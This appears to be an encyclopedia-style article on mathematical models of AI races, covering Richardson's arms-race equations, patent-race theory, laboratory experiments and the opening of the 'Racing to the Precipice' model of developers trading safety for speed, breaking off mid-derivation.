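# AI races modelled as progress toward a finish line

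## Weapons stocks and finish lines: two ways to model a race

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states try to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals, or to build it sooner. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers study these races with mathematical models. They specify what each player has, what it can do next and what it stands to gain or lose, then work out how the race unfolds.

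Many models of AI competition have a finish line. It is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and the first player to reach it takes all or nearly all of the prize. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, two developers compete until one of them deploys AGI. The game then ends, and the slower developer gets almost none of the market.

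Action-reaction models, an older family, have no finish line. They grew out of attempts to explain the weapons build-up before the First World War, and in them each side adds arms because the other side has them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses two linked equations of this kind to describe a contest between AI capabilities.

Popular writing often likens AI competition to the US–Soviet nuclear arms race. Scholars mostly resist the label, according to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon, though they accept that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military AI. The defence analyst Paul Scharre also objects that military spending on AI falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks real arms races, according to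 *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). Whatever the competition is called, the choice of model matters because a player that falls behind behaves differently in a model of weapons stocks than in a model of progress toward a finish line.

### What a state variable settles

A state variable is a quantity that a model tracks over time and on which the players' choices depend. *Some simple models of arms races* (Intriligator, 1964) gives each of two contenders one state variable, its stock of weapons. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) studies a patent race in the laboratory. Its state variables are the firms' distances from a fixed target, measured by how much more knowledge each firm needs to reach it.

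The choice between these models determines which questions can be answered. A model that tracks warheads can forecast how many each side will have in ten years, but it cannot predict a winner, because no number of warheads counts as winning. A model that tracks the distance to a discovery can predict who will win and when, but it ends once the discovery is made. Someone modelling AI has to decide whether the rivals are accumulating something like warheads (perhaps chips or deployed systems) or progressing toward a goal.

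### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a Quaker physicist who made his name in the mathematics of weather. He began writing down the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model of an arms race tracks two stocks, x for country A and y for country B:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of the first line is the speed at which A's stock is changing. The term ky is A's reaction to B's weapons. The more B has, the faster A builds, and k measures how strongly A responds. The term −ax is fatigue, because the cost of the weapons A already has slows further building. The constant g is grievance, meaning hostility that does not depend on anyone's weapons, and it can be negative if A is content. The second line describes B in the same way.

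Grievance alone can start a race. If both sides scrap all their weapons while the grievance terms g and h are positive, both stocks immediately begin to grow again, which is why Richardson wrote that "mutual disarmament without satisfaction is not permanent".

To find where the process might settle, set both speeds to zero and solve. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give the answer:

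x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

Writers on arms races call this point an equilibrium, but "resting point" is less confusing because game theorists use "equilibrium" for something else. After a disturbance, the stocks return to the resting point if ab is greater than kl and move away from it if ab is smaller. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret this condition as a comparison between economic self-restraint (ab) and mutual fear (kl).

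If k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 1, then ab = 4 is greater than kl = 1, so the process settles. The formula gives (2 + 1)/(4 − 1) = 1 for each side. Two countries that start with nothing arm quickly at first, then more slowly, and level off at 1.

If the reaction coefficients rise to k = l = 3 and the other values stay the same, fear outweighs restraint by 9 to 4. The formula gives a resting point of −1, which no stock of weapons starting from zero can reach. Each stock instead climbs to about 1.7 after one unit of time, 6.4 after two, 19 after three and 147 after five, and nothing in the equations stops the growth. Richardson thought such growth could lead to war, but the model contains no decision to attack, and it could equally describe a race that ends in bankruptcy.

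No country stays ahead for long in the runaway case either. If both countries have the same coefficients, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between their stocks shrinks at the rate a + k. With a = 2 and k = 3, a country that starts 10 units ahead is less than 0.1 ahead one time unit later, while both stocks grow without limit.

Goodwill does not always prevent the explosion. If reactions stay strong but both sides are content, with g = h = −1, the resting point is 1 for each side and is unstable. Both sides disarm if their combined stocks start below 2. If the total starts above 2, both stocks grow without limit, even though neither side bears a grudge. Richardson suspected from this case that much of what people condemn as aggression is really defensiveness. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* applies the same sort of boundary,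 between containment and runaway growth, to AI capabilities.

Slow reactions can also destabilize a pair of countries whose weapons stocks would otherwise settle. Faria and Martynyuk assume that both countries respond to past stocks, because intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory construction take time. Beyond a certain delay, the equilibrium becomes unstable and the stocks begin to swing. For the stable example above, their formula gives a limit of π/6, or about half a unit of time.

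### How well the equations fit

Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, from 1909 to 1913. He took x and y to be each alliance's defence budget minus its exports to the other, on the view that trade offsets threat. For simplicity, he gave both alliances the same coefficients. Adding the two equations then predicts that the combined budget's yearly growth should lie on a straight line when plotted against its size. The total rose from £199.2 million to £289.0 million over the period, and the four year-to-year points fall close to a line. Its slope, about 0.73 per year, estimates k − a, so reaction outweighed fatigue, as in the runaway case.

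The fit is good, but it rests on only four points and uses only the combined budget, so it cannot show whether either alliance was responding to the other. Spending that grew exponentially for purely domestic reasons could produce a similar line. This is a general problem with the model, as Smith points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020), a review of a century of work on the equations. A military-industrial complex in each country, or both countries' fear of a third, can produce exponential growth without either country reacting to the other.

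Smith concludes that the later statistical work offers "limited time-series evidence for stable equations" of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases. Their military spending looked like a steady action-reaction process from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) found that the two countries' military budgets were linked over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's equations require.

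Some results fit the model better. *Rivalry Dynamics*, a study of Indian and Pakistani budgets from 1972 to 2020, found that the rival's spending pushes a country's budget up and that its own previous spending pulls the budget down, much as reaction and fatigue would. But an estimate over the whole period may average across the break that Smith describes. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, concluded that the coefficients of an arms race are unlikely to stay constant over time and that the empirical literature largely supports this. If so, a model's good fit in one decade is weak evidence that it will fit the next.

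Part of the difficulty is that the theory is vague. *The Richardson theory of 'arms races'* (1975) begins with the problem of what the theory refers to, since Richardson seems first to formulate it in stocks of armaments but tested it with yearly budgets. Smith also lists three readings of the coefficient a: exhaustion from spending, the speed at which a country moves toward a desired stock, and bureaucratic inertia. An analyst who can choose among so many measures and meanings can keep searching until some version fits. AI capability is harder to count than battleships, so this problem is worse for anyone who applies the equations to AI.

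### A race to a line

In the simplest finish-line model, each player accumulates progress, and the game ends when one reaches a fixed level and takes the prize. The economist Martin Osborne works through a small example in the textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*. Two players take turns. On each turn, a player may stay put for free, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4, so moving faster costs more per step. The prize is worth between 6 and 7 to each player. The loser gets nothing and still bears the cost of its steps.

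Suppose the leader is two steps from the finish line, the follower is three away, and the leader moves first. The leader takes one step. The follower can take at most two steps on its turn, which would leave it one short, and the leader would finish on the next turn. Anything the follower spent would be wasted, so it spends nothing. The leader then takes its second step and finishes at a total cost of 2.

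This pair of strategies is an equilibrium in the game theorist's sense because neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The follower cannot win by moving, and the leader would only use more resources by rushing. This kind of equilibrium can hold while progress is still changing on every turn, whereas Richardson's resting point is reached only when weapons stocks have stopped changing.

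Working backward from the finish line this way determines the outcome from every starting position. At most one player ever moves. If both start at the same distance from the line and within reach of the prize, the player with the first turn wins. If both are more than six steps away, neither moves, because even seven single steps cost more than the prize is worth.

The follower gives up because of what the leader could do, even if the leader never has to do it. If both players start three steps away and the second tries to catch up after the leader's first step, the leader responds with a double step, which brings its total cost to 5, and still comes out ahead. A leader whose total cost could not exceed 3 could not respond this way, and the outcome might change. Osborne also suggests that uncertainty about a rival's costs could keep both players in the race, because a player who might be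 facing a weak opponent has some reason to try. His example simplifies the model in Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), where the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

Many models leave the time of success to chance, because research does not advance in steps of known length. They use a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If one laboratory has a constant hazard rate of 0.2 per year, another has 0.1, and their successes are independent, the first has a two-in-three chance of winning. The second laboratory's one-in-three chance may be enough to keep it in the race. In some models, accumulated knowledge raises the hazard rate, so progress makes success more likely but does not guarantee it.

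Players in these models also compare costs now with a prize later by discounting the prize. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, 100 a year from now is worth 90 today, and 100 five years from now is worth about 59. If players discount heavily, a distant prize may not be worth pursuing. Harris and Vickers list the players' discount rates among the factors that decide who wins, along with their efficiency, starting distances and valuations of the prize.

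### The two families side by side

| | Richardson's equations | The simple finish-line race |
|---|---|---|
| What accumulates | Weapons, or spending on them | Progress toward a fixed level |
| Does it decay? | Fatigue drags the stock down | No, a step taken stays taken |
| What matters | The size of each stock | The order of arrival |
| Is there an end? | No | Yes, when the first player arrives |
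| How players act | They follow a fixed rule | They choose the best available strategy |
| Response to a rival's large lead | Faster build-up | Possibly none at all |

Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Racers in a finish-line model look ahead, work out whether they can reach the line first and act accordingly. This foresight might seem to explain the last row of the table, as if Richardson's countries would give up too if they looked ahead.

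In *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), the political scientist James Fearon objected that states in Richardson's model "react automatically", and built a model in which they choose. In every period each state decides whether to add a unit of arms and then whether to attack. Arms never decay, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. In equilibrium two equal states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. If m is 1.5, they stop at three units each. If m is close to 1, so a slight advantage is enough to win, they build for a very long time.

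In this model, players optimise and weapons stocks do not decay, yet a state that has fallen slightly behind usually builds to catch up, at least when arms are cheap or the states are patient. The leader usually does not build. The follower gives up only when the gap is so wide that the leader can conquer it whatever the follower does. Further arms are then wasted, just as further steps are for a beaten racer. Foresight therefore makes a follower quit only when it foresees an event that ends the contest and that it can no longer prevent.

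The finish-line model depends heavily on whether a definite event ends the race. The historian Joseph Maiolo, whose remark Smith discusses, warned that the sporting metaphor can mislead because athletic races have clear start and finish lines and arms races do not. The warning also applies to AI if there turns out to be no clear point at which AGI is reached.

The difference in the last row of the table is also the easiest to observe. In Richardson's two equations, one more unit in the rival's stock always raises a country's rate of build-up, by k or l, however far behind the country already is. In a finish-line race, one more step by the leader can cut the follower's effort to zero. Richardson saw that this part of his model was too simple, observing that arms are meant to overawe as well as to defend. *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (Richardson, 1951) presents a later version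 of the equations with added coefficients for "submissiveness", though Richardson called any such treatment of large groups a caricature. The clear contrast is therefore between finish-line races and his basic pair of equations, and a country that stopped arming because a rival was far ahead would be evidence against the basic pair only.

Laboratory experiments with a finish line lean toward the racers' pattern. Kassab and Xie's subjects invested most when they were level with their rival, less when they led and least when they trailed, although an earlier experiment by Daniel Zizzo had found that leaders invested no more than followers. Kassab and Xie told their subjects what the target and the prize were. Companies and governments working on AI have no such instructions, and how they respond to a rival's lead will depend partly on whether they believe there is a finish line.

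## What a lead does to effort in patent races

In a patent race, several firms spend money on research, and the first to make a particular discovery gets the patent while the others get little or nothing. Economists have modelled such races since the late 1970s, and much of the theory of how a lead changes effort comes from their models, whose results conflict. Depending on how research turns into a discovery, a small lead can be worthless or can make the rival drop out at once, and in some models the follower works harder than the leader.

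### Races in which nobody can be ahead

In the early models, research resembles buying lottery tickets. Each firm chooses a research effort x, which is also its hazard rate, so the chance that it has succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−xt). Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, sets out the main versions. In the one that Lee and Wilde published in 1980, a firm pays a running cost c(x) until somebody makes the discovery. With a prize V, a discount rate r and a total effort X across all firms, its expected payoff is

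(xV − c(x)) / (r + X)

less any fixed cost of entering. The top of the fraction is what the firm expects to gain per year while the race lasts. The bottom turns that yearly figure into a total, which shrinks as X grows because more combined effort ends the race sooner. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, x/X.

Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) instead have each firm pay for all its research at the start. This looks like a bookkeeping detail, but it reverses a result. When more rivals enter, each of Loury's firms does less research, whereas each of Lee and Wilde's firms works faster. (A firm that works faster may still spend less in all, because the race is over sooner.)

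None of these firms can be ahead, as Vickers shows with a short calculation. Suppose a firm has done u units of research without success. The chance that z more units will also fail is e^(−(u+z)) / e^(−u) = e^(−z), which does not depend on u. A firm with a hazard rate of 1 a year has a 39% chance of making the discovery in the next six months, whether it started today or has already searched for ten years. This could describe a search in which every trial is independent, such as screening compounds at random, but it is a poor description of research that builds on earlier work.

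Reinganum (1981, 1982) let firms adjust their effort continuously based on everyone's accumulated knowledge. In equilibrium, they ignore that knowledge, and their effort depends only on the date. Effort rises over time, without limit if the race has no closing date. Vickers attributed the rise largely to Reinganum's odd assumption that firms discount their costs but not the prize, which makes the prize keep growing relative to the cost of pursuing it. When he discounted both and removed the closing date, effort became constant and equal to that of Lee and Wilde's firms.

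### How a month's head start can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) lets past research affect a firm's chance of discovery. In its simplest model, a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience, meaning the time it has spent on research. Two firms have the same technology and running cost, but one starts earlier, and a firm that stops cannot come back. Research loses money at first, because the chance of an early discovery is too small to cover the cost, but becomes profitable later. A firm on its own would expect a profit over the whole project, but if two firms both carried on until the discovery, each would expect a loss.

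Under these conditions the race has only one equilibrium, in which the early starter does the research and the other firm stays out, however short the head start. Economists call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small quantity.

A simplified numerical example illustrates the argument. The prize is worth 10, research costs 4 a year and nobody discounts. A firm has no chance of success in its first year of work, and after that its hazard rate is 1 a year. A firm on its own spends 4 in the first year and expects to spend another 4 before it wins 10, for an expected profit of 2. Two firms that start together and never quit each spend 4 in the first year. Each then has an even chance of winning the prize, and that chance is worth 5. Each also expects to spend another 2, because the race lasts another half-year on average, so each has an expected loss of 1.

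If one firm has a month's head start, backward reasoning shows that the other never starts. When the leader has a little under ten months of its barren year left, it has sunk enough of the cost that it would break even from there on, even against a rival that never quits. After that, nothing the follower does can make it quit. At the same moment the follower still expects to lose about 0.8 by staying, so it quits. Because both firms can foresee this, the leader has no reason to give up earlier, and the follower would be paying only to reach the point at which it gives up.

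If both competitors had carried on to the end, the follower would have won 46% of the time. It stays out anyway, because the leader always has more experience and so always reaches the break-even point first. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that a follower needs some hope of becoming the favourite, not just a chance of winning, to stay in the race.

The result depends on two of the conditions, that firms cannot commit themselves in advance and that the prize cannot support two racers. If the follower could commit to research no matter what, the leader would quit instead. With a prize of 14 instead of 10, the follower in the example expects a profit of about 0.6 even if the leader never quits, so it stays in the race. Anyone who applies ε-preemption to AI therefore has to argue that the prize is too small, relative to the cost, for two developers to pursue. That is hard to reconcile with the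 common claim that the prize is immense, unless costs have grown to match.

### How a follower can get back in front

Fudenberg and colleagues use "leapfrogging" to mean overtaking a rival in accumulated knowledge, not making the final discovery by luck while still behind. They describe two ways leapfrogging can happen.

Research may come in stages. Suppose a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on a patentable design, and the timing of both is random. The less experienced firm may make the preliminary invention first. Its chance of winning then jumps above its rival's, and the rival may quit. Depending on the costs and the prize, a firm that starts behind may drop out immediately, race until a cut-off date, or drop out only if the leader completes the first stage early.

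A firm that has worked on the first stage past the cut-off date is too close to the preliminary invention to give up, even if its rival gets there first. A breakthrough by the follower can therefore make the leader drop out only if it comes early enough, so the invention is worth less to the follower the longer it takes.

Firms may also learn of each other's progress only after a delay. A model of this delay uses the single and double steps of Osborne's race, but both firms move at the same time in each period, and neither sees the other's choice until the period ends. If both cross the finish line in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

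A follower two or more steps behind gives up, since even a double step leaves it behind. The leader then takes single steps to the finish. Firms that are level and close enough to the finish both take double steps. When the gap is one step, each firm has to randomize its choice. If the leader were sure to take a single step, the follower would take two and draw level. If the leader were sure to take two, the follower would quit, and the leader's second step would have been unnecessary.

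Suppose the prize is 10, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. The leader is one step from the finish line and the follower is two steps away. In equilibrium, the leader takes a double step 40% of the time and the follower quits 60% of the time. In 24% of races the follower catches up exactly, and a coin toss decides who gets the prize. The follower's expected payoff is zero whether it tries or quits, so it is willing to choose between them at random.

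If firms receive news of each other twice as often, the largest gap at which a follower will keep competing is half as big. With instant news, any gap ends the race. In this model, secrecy therefore keeps a race going, while close monitoring lets the leader win with little effort. A larger prize does not bring a follower that is two steps behind back into the race, but it lengthens the stretch over which level firms work at full speed and makes both firms try harder when they are only one step apart.

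### A race in two stages

The firms in these models can do little to vary their speed. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985), firms choose their speed freely at every moment. Each firm must complete two equally difficult stages, which can be thought of as research and development, and always knows which stage the other has reached. A firm's speed is the hazard rate p it chooses for completing its current stage. It pays c(p) per unit of time, including a fixed cost for staying in the race, and each further increase in speed costs more than the last. The prize is W and the discount rate is r.

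Write V10 for the value of the race to a firm that has completed one stage when its rival has completed none. V01 is then the follower's value, V00 the value to each firm at the start and V11 the value to each when both have passed the first stage. The hazard rates carry the same subscripts. Working backward from the most advanced position gives four equations:

V11 = (p11·W − c(p11)) / (r + 2·p11)

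V10 = (p10·W + p01·V11 − c(p10)) / (r + p10 + p01)

V01 = (p01·V11 − c(p01)) / (r + p10 + p01)

V00 = (p00·V10 + p00·V01 − c(p00)) / (r + 2·p00)

In the leader's equation, the leader wins W at the rate p10. Its rival draws level at the rate p01, which leaves the leader with V11. The follower's equation has no W because the follower must draw level before it can win.

Each firm sets its speed so that the marginal cost of going faster equals the gain from its next success. That gain is W − V10 for the leader and V11 − V01 for the follower.

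The table uses an example with fixed effort to illustrate the sizes involved, comparing running costs of 3 and 4 a year. Every active firm has a hazard rate of 1 a year in each stage, the prize is 10 and nobody discounts future payoffs.

| Position | Value, cost 3 | Gain from next success, cost 3 | Value, cost 4 | Gain from next success, cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in stage one | 1.25 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
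| Leader | 5.25 | 4.75 | 6 | 4 |
| Follower | 0.25 | 3.25 | 0 (quits) | none |
| Both in stage two | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3 | 7 |

The follower has a one in four chance of winning, because it has an even chance of passing stage one before the leader finishes, and then an even chance of winning once the two are level. Its expected winnings are therefore 2.5. It can expect to be in the race for nine more months. At a running cost of 3 a year, that costs 2.25, so it stays in for an expected gain of 0.25. At a running cost of 4, it costs 3, so the follower quits. The follower breaks even at a running cost of 3⅓.

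The leader does better when research is more expensive, with a value of 6 rather than 5.25, because the rival drops out and this helps the leader more than the extra cost hurts it. At the start, when neither firm knows which will lead, both prefer cheaper research.

Effort is fixed in this example, but the gains from success suggest how hard firms would work if they could choose. At a cost of 3, the follower has the least to gain from its next success, the leader has more, and two firms level in stage two have the most. Grossman and Shapiro prove that effort follows this order in general. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder if the follower draws level. The former leader does so because its position has worsened, which leaves it more to gain from winning. In the example, its value falls from 5.25 to 3.5, so winning now adds 6.5 rather than 4.75.

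A firm that has just taken the lead may speed up or slow down. Being closer to the prize gives it a reason to work harder if it discounts the future. But its rival may slow down or quit, and a firm under less pressure tends to ease off. Grossman and Shapiro ran simulations over a wide range of prizes, costs and discount rates. In most runs where the follower stayed, the leader sped up. Where the follower quit, the leader sped up mainly when the discount rate was high or extra speed was very costly. The example at a cost of 4 has no discounting, and the leader's gain from success drops from 5 to 4 after the rival quits, so the leader would ease off.

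No firm in the simulations worked harder after falling behind, but Grossman and Shapiro constructed a case in which one would. Firms in this case can choose only a slow speed, which is free, or a fast speed, which costs money. For certain prizes, both firms go slowly until one of them completes the first stage, and then both go fast. So falling behind typically discourages a firm in their model, but not always.

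### Sharing the halfway result

A leader could also license its halfway result to the follower. Both firms would then be in stage two, with a joint value of 2·V11 instead of V10 + V01. At a running cost of 3, the licence raises their joint value from 5.5 to 7 because the follower no longer spends money rediscovering what the leader knows. At a running cost of 4, the joint value is 6 with or without the licence. The follower had already left the race, so the licence saves no duplicated work and brings back a rival.

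When firms can vary their effort, licensing has a further drawback for them, because it moves them into the position where they compete hardest. Grossman and Shapiro found licensing most attractive when firms discount heavily, which makes a second laboratory valuable, and when extra speed is costly enough to limit competition in the final contest. A large prize makes licensing less attractive if the follower would have stayed in the race without a licence.

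A government might instead grant a patent on the halfway result, which would remove the loser from the race. At a running cost of 3, the leader's position is then worth 7, more than the 5.5 that both firms' positions are worth together without the patent. The value of the race to each firm at the start rises from 1.25 to 2. These figures assume fixed effort, but when firms can choose their speed, a patent at the halfway point can make them put more effort into reaching it first. Grossman and Shapiro found cases in which such patents raise joint profits once the halfway result exists but lower the joint profits that firms expect at the start.

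In *Optimal Rules for Patent Races* (2002), Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin examine where a government should put the finish line. They point out that drug companies can patent a drug before proving that it is safe and effective, so most of the race is over well before the research is. If the competing firms have similar costs, an early patent is better in their model because it avoids wasteful duplication. If costs differ and the patent office cannot tell which firm is more efficient, a longer race helps filter out the inefficient firm, which is less likely to win many stages by luck than to win one.

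Firms could also run the first stage as a joint venture and compete only in the second. In the example, with a running cost of 3, the venture is worth 4 to the two firms together, against 2.5 if they race from the start. With a running cost of 4, both options are worth 2. Grossman and Shapiro found that if firms can vary their effort, a joint venture could even reduce profits, typically when fixed costs are large or the prize is small. In those cases the follower in a race would have quit and left the leader to finish unopposed, whereas a joint venture guarantees a contest in the second stage. These comparisons cover only the firms' profits, and the public may prefer the contest.

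### When a player is far enough ahead

Osborne's example simplifies the race by Harris and Vickers, which also contains no luck but lets each player move as far on its turn as it is willing to pay for. Vickers gives the full argument in his thesis. He first finds, for each player, the greatest distance from the finish line that it could cover in a single move without spending more than the prize is worth to it. He then finds the greatest distance from which the player would be willing to start if its first move had to bring it within that first distance of the finish line, and he repeats this step outward.

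These distances divide all possible positions into four areas. In each of two areas, a particular player wins at the pace it would choose alone, whoever moves first. In the third, whoever moves first wins by jumping far enough to guarantee the win and then slowing to the pace it would choose alone. In the fourth, the prize is too far away to be worth pursuing, so nobody moves. Rivalry can therefore change the winner's first move but not its later moves.

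Being far enough ahead depends on how much each player wants the prize as well as on distance. A player further from the finish line can make its rival give up if it wants the prize much more, because the rival knows that any reasonable effort would meet a larger one. Vickers also describes a variant in which one player cares only about keeping the prize from the other. This motive gives that player a strategic advantage.

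*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added luck to the race. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. The same holds under certain conditions in a second model, where each player's own progress matters as well as the gap. Vickers had analysed a similar contest in his thesis and compared it to a tug-of-war, because the prize goes to the first player to get a set number of stages ahead. Once someone takes the lead in that contest, both players' effort falls markedly. Unlike in the race without luck, the follower does not quit outright, but the leader becomes very likely to win.

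### When the leader can coast

In all these models that allow for a lead, the follower either leaves or, as a rule, works less hard than the leader. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, obtained the opposite by changing how past research affects the chance of discovery. A firm in this model has a stock of knowledge z, which grows with its current research effort u and may decay as staff leave or forget. Its hazard rate is

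λu + γz^ψ

where λ measures how much current research helps and γ how much accumulated knowledge helps. The exponent ψ sets whether each extra unit of knowledge adds as much as the last (ψ = 1), or more (ψ above 1), or less. If γ is zero, knowledge does not count and the race is memoryless again.

Suppose a laboratory grows cultures of bacteria, each of which may turn out to be the discovery. If it already has many cultures growing, it has a good chance of success even if it starts no new ones, so it can cut back, unlike a laboratory with none. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. It opposes the effect in Grossman and Shapiro's race, where a firm that completes a stage has more to gain from its next success than a firm still in the first stage.

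Doraszelski could not solve the model on paper, so he computed its equilibria for well over a thousand parameter combinations. With ψ = 1, the follower always spent more than the leader, and the gap in knowledge closed over time. With ψ = 2, the follower outspent the leader at every pair of knowledge stocks in only 13% of cases, though the gap closed at every pair in 68%. A follower that starts with very little knowledge tends to hold back under ψ = 2, then tries to catch up once it has built a large enough stock.

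A lead remains valuable even when the leader eases off. In one run with ψ = 1, the leader began with one and a half times the knowledge that firms hold in the long run, and the follower began with none. The leader could ease off because the follower, despite spending more throughout, had only a 28% chance of winning the race.

The size of the prize also matters, more than it does in the race with delayed observation. In the ψ = 1 case, a firm facing a small prize cuts its effort as its rival's knowledge grows. When Doraszelski made the prize a hundred times larger, firms responded to a rival's progress by spending more. This rising response looks rather like Richardson's, although this race has a finish line. A follower speeding up after a rival's advance therefore does not by itself show that a race has no finish line.

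Doraszelski cites field evidence that trailing firms do try to catch up. Makers of high-end computers that fell behind the technological frontier worked to regain it, and disk-drive firms behind the industry leader were more likely to innovate. When Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project brought its target date forward by two years. Doraszelski calls such catching up "action-reaction", but the term has a different meaning in models of arms races. The industry studies are imperfect tests because computer and disk-drive makers compete over one product after another, so a firm that has lost one race may be working on the next.

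The result depends on the hazard rate adding the contributions of accumulated knowledge and current effort. Knowledge can then produce the discovery by itself, so it substitutes for current effort. If the two were multiplied instead, knowledge would be useless without current research, and Doraszelski expects that this would strengthen the leader's incentive to invest relative to the follower's. For AI, the effect of a lead depends on whether a developer's past research lets it slow down or makes each additional researcher and chip more productive. A developer whose existing models speed up its next round of research is closer to the multiplicative case, where the leader has more reason to keep up its effort.

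### Races in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can set the rules that they would have to guess in a field study. Kassab and Xie based their experiment on the race with delayed observation. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to invest 0, 1 or 2 points, then see each other's choices. The first to reach 16 points wins 20 units of experimental money. One point costs 0.2 units and two points cost 0.8. If both players invest in a round, each receives an extra point, which represents knowledge spilling over between firms. Players who tie split the prize.

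The experiment had 94 subjects, each of whom ran ten races against changing opponents, for a total of 470 races. Half the races began near zero and half began eight points further on. Some pairs started level, and in others one player had a head start of two or four points. In theory, players who start level should both invest 2 points every round to the end. If one player has a head start of two or more points, the leader should invest 1 point a round and the follower nothing. In the longer races, a leader with a two-point head start should therefore earn 17.2 units and the follower nothing, whereas players who start level should earn 5.2 each.

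On average, the subjects' effort followed the predicted order. In the longer races, mean effort was 1.65 points a round for players who were level, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Overall, 62.4% of decisions matched the equilibrium.

Players' choices differed from the theory mostly when the gap was small. The table shows how often players made certain choices when the gap was two, three or four points. At these gaps, theory predicts that every follower invests nothing and no leader invests 2.

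| Gap in points | Followers investing nothing | Followers investing 2 | Leaders investing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 31% | 51% |

At a gap of two, most followers tried to catch up and most leaders worked hard to stay ahead. Followers did not give up consistently until the gap reached five or more, when they did so 94% of the time on average. Preemption did occur, but it took a much larger lead than it does in theory.

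This extra effort wastes money. Kassab and Xie compared each pair's combined earnings with the most it could have earned. Pairs that began with a two-point gap lost 20% in the longer races and 10% in the shorter ones, where theory predicts no loss. Pairs that began level lost 27% and 14%, less than the predicted 38% and 17%, probably because one player often fell behind during the race and both then spent less.

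Inexperience may explain some of the stubbornness, since choices moved closer to the equilibrium in the second half of each session. The stakes were also low. At Kassab and Xie's exchange rate, investing 2 points cost a player 20 Canadian cents, so a follower could keep investing out of pride or curiosity at little expense. Spillovers also contributed, as players invested more in a round if they had received an extra point in the previous one. The experiment doesn't show how a company would behave with billions at stake, but it gives some reason to doubt that a narrow lead makes people quit as readily as the equations imply.

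Kassab and Xie also review earlier experiments, which fit the theory less well or test other parts of it. Zizzo (2002) directly tested the 1987 model by Harris and Vickers and found only limited support for it. Leaders in the experiment invested no more than followers. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied races that go on indefinitely with many prizes. Their subjects responded less to changes in costs and prizes than the standard equilibrium predicts, and a model in which players sometimes make mistakes fitted the data better. Silipo (2005) let players choose whether to cooperate on research. Pairs that started level were more likely to cooperate than pairs with a leader and a follower, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish line.

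## How a winner-take-all prize lowers safety

In the patent races described so far, a firm that wins carelessly harms nobody. But a developer of advanced AI might win by skipping precautions and then cause a shared disaster, one that also harms its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is the standard short model of this problem. Later work builds on it, including *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

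### A race settled by one comparison

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

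A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much worse a rival's success is for the team than its own. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins. At e = 1, the prize is winner-take-all, and a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

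The number µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that is rarely enough to make up for low capability. If µ is 0.1, a team that drops its precautions can overtake even the most capable rival that keeps them.

The model does not include progress over time. Capability is fixed at the start, each team chooses its level of safety once, and one comparison of scores decides the winner. No team can pull ahead, ease off or give up halfway, as firms in patent races do. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams in a real race might reach the same result gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts, but the model gives only the end point.

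### When no team knows its capability

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about what teams know. Under the simplest, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Because the teams are identical, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

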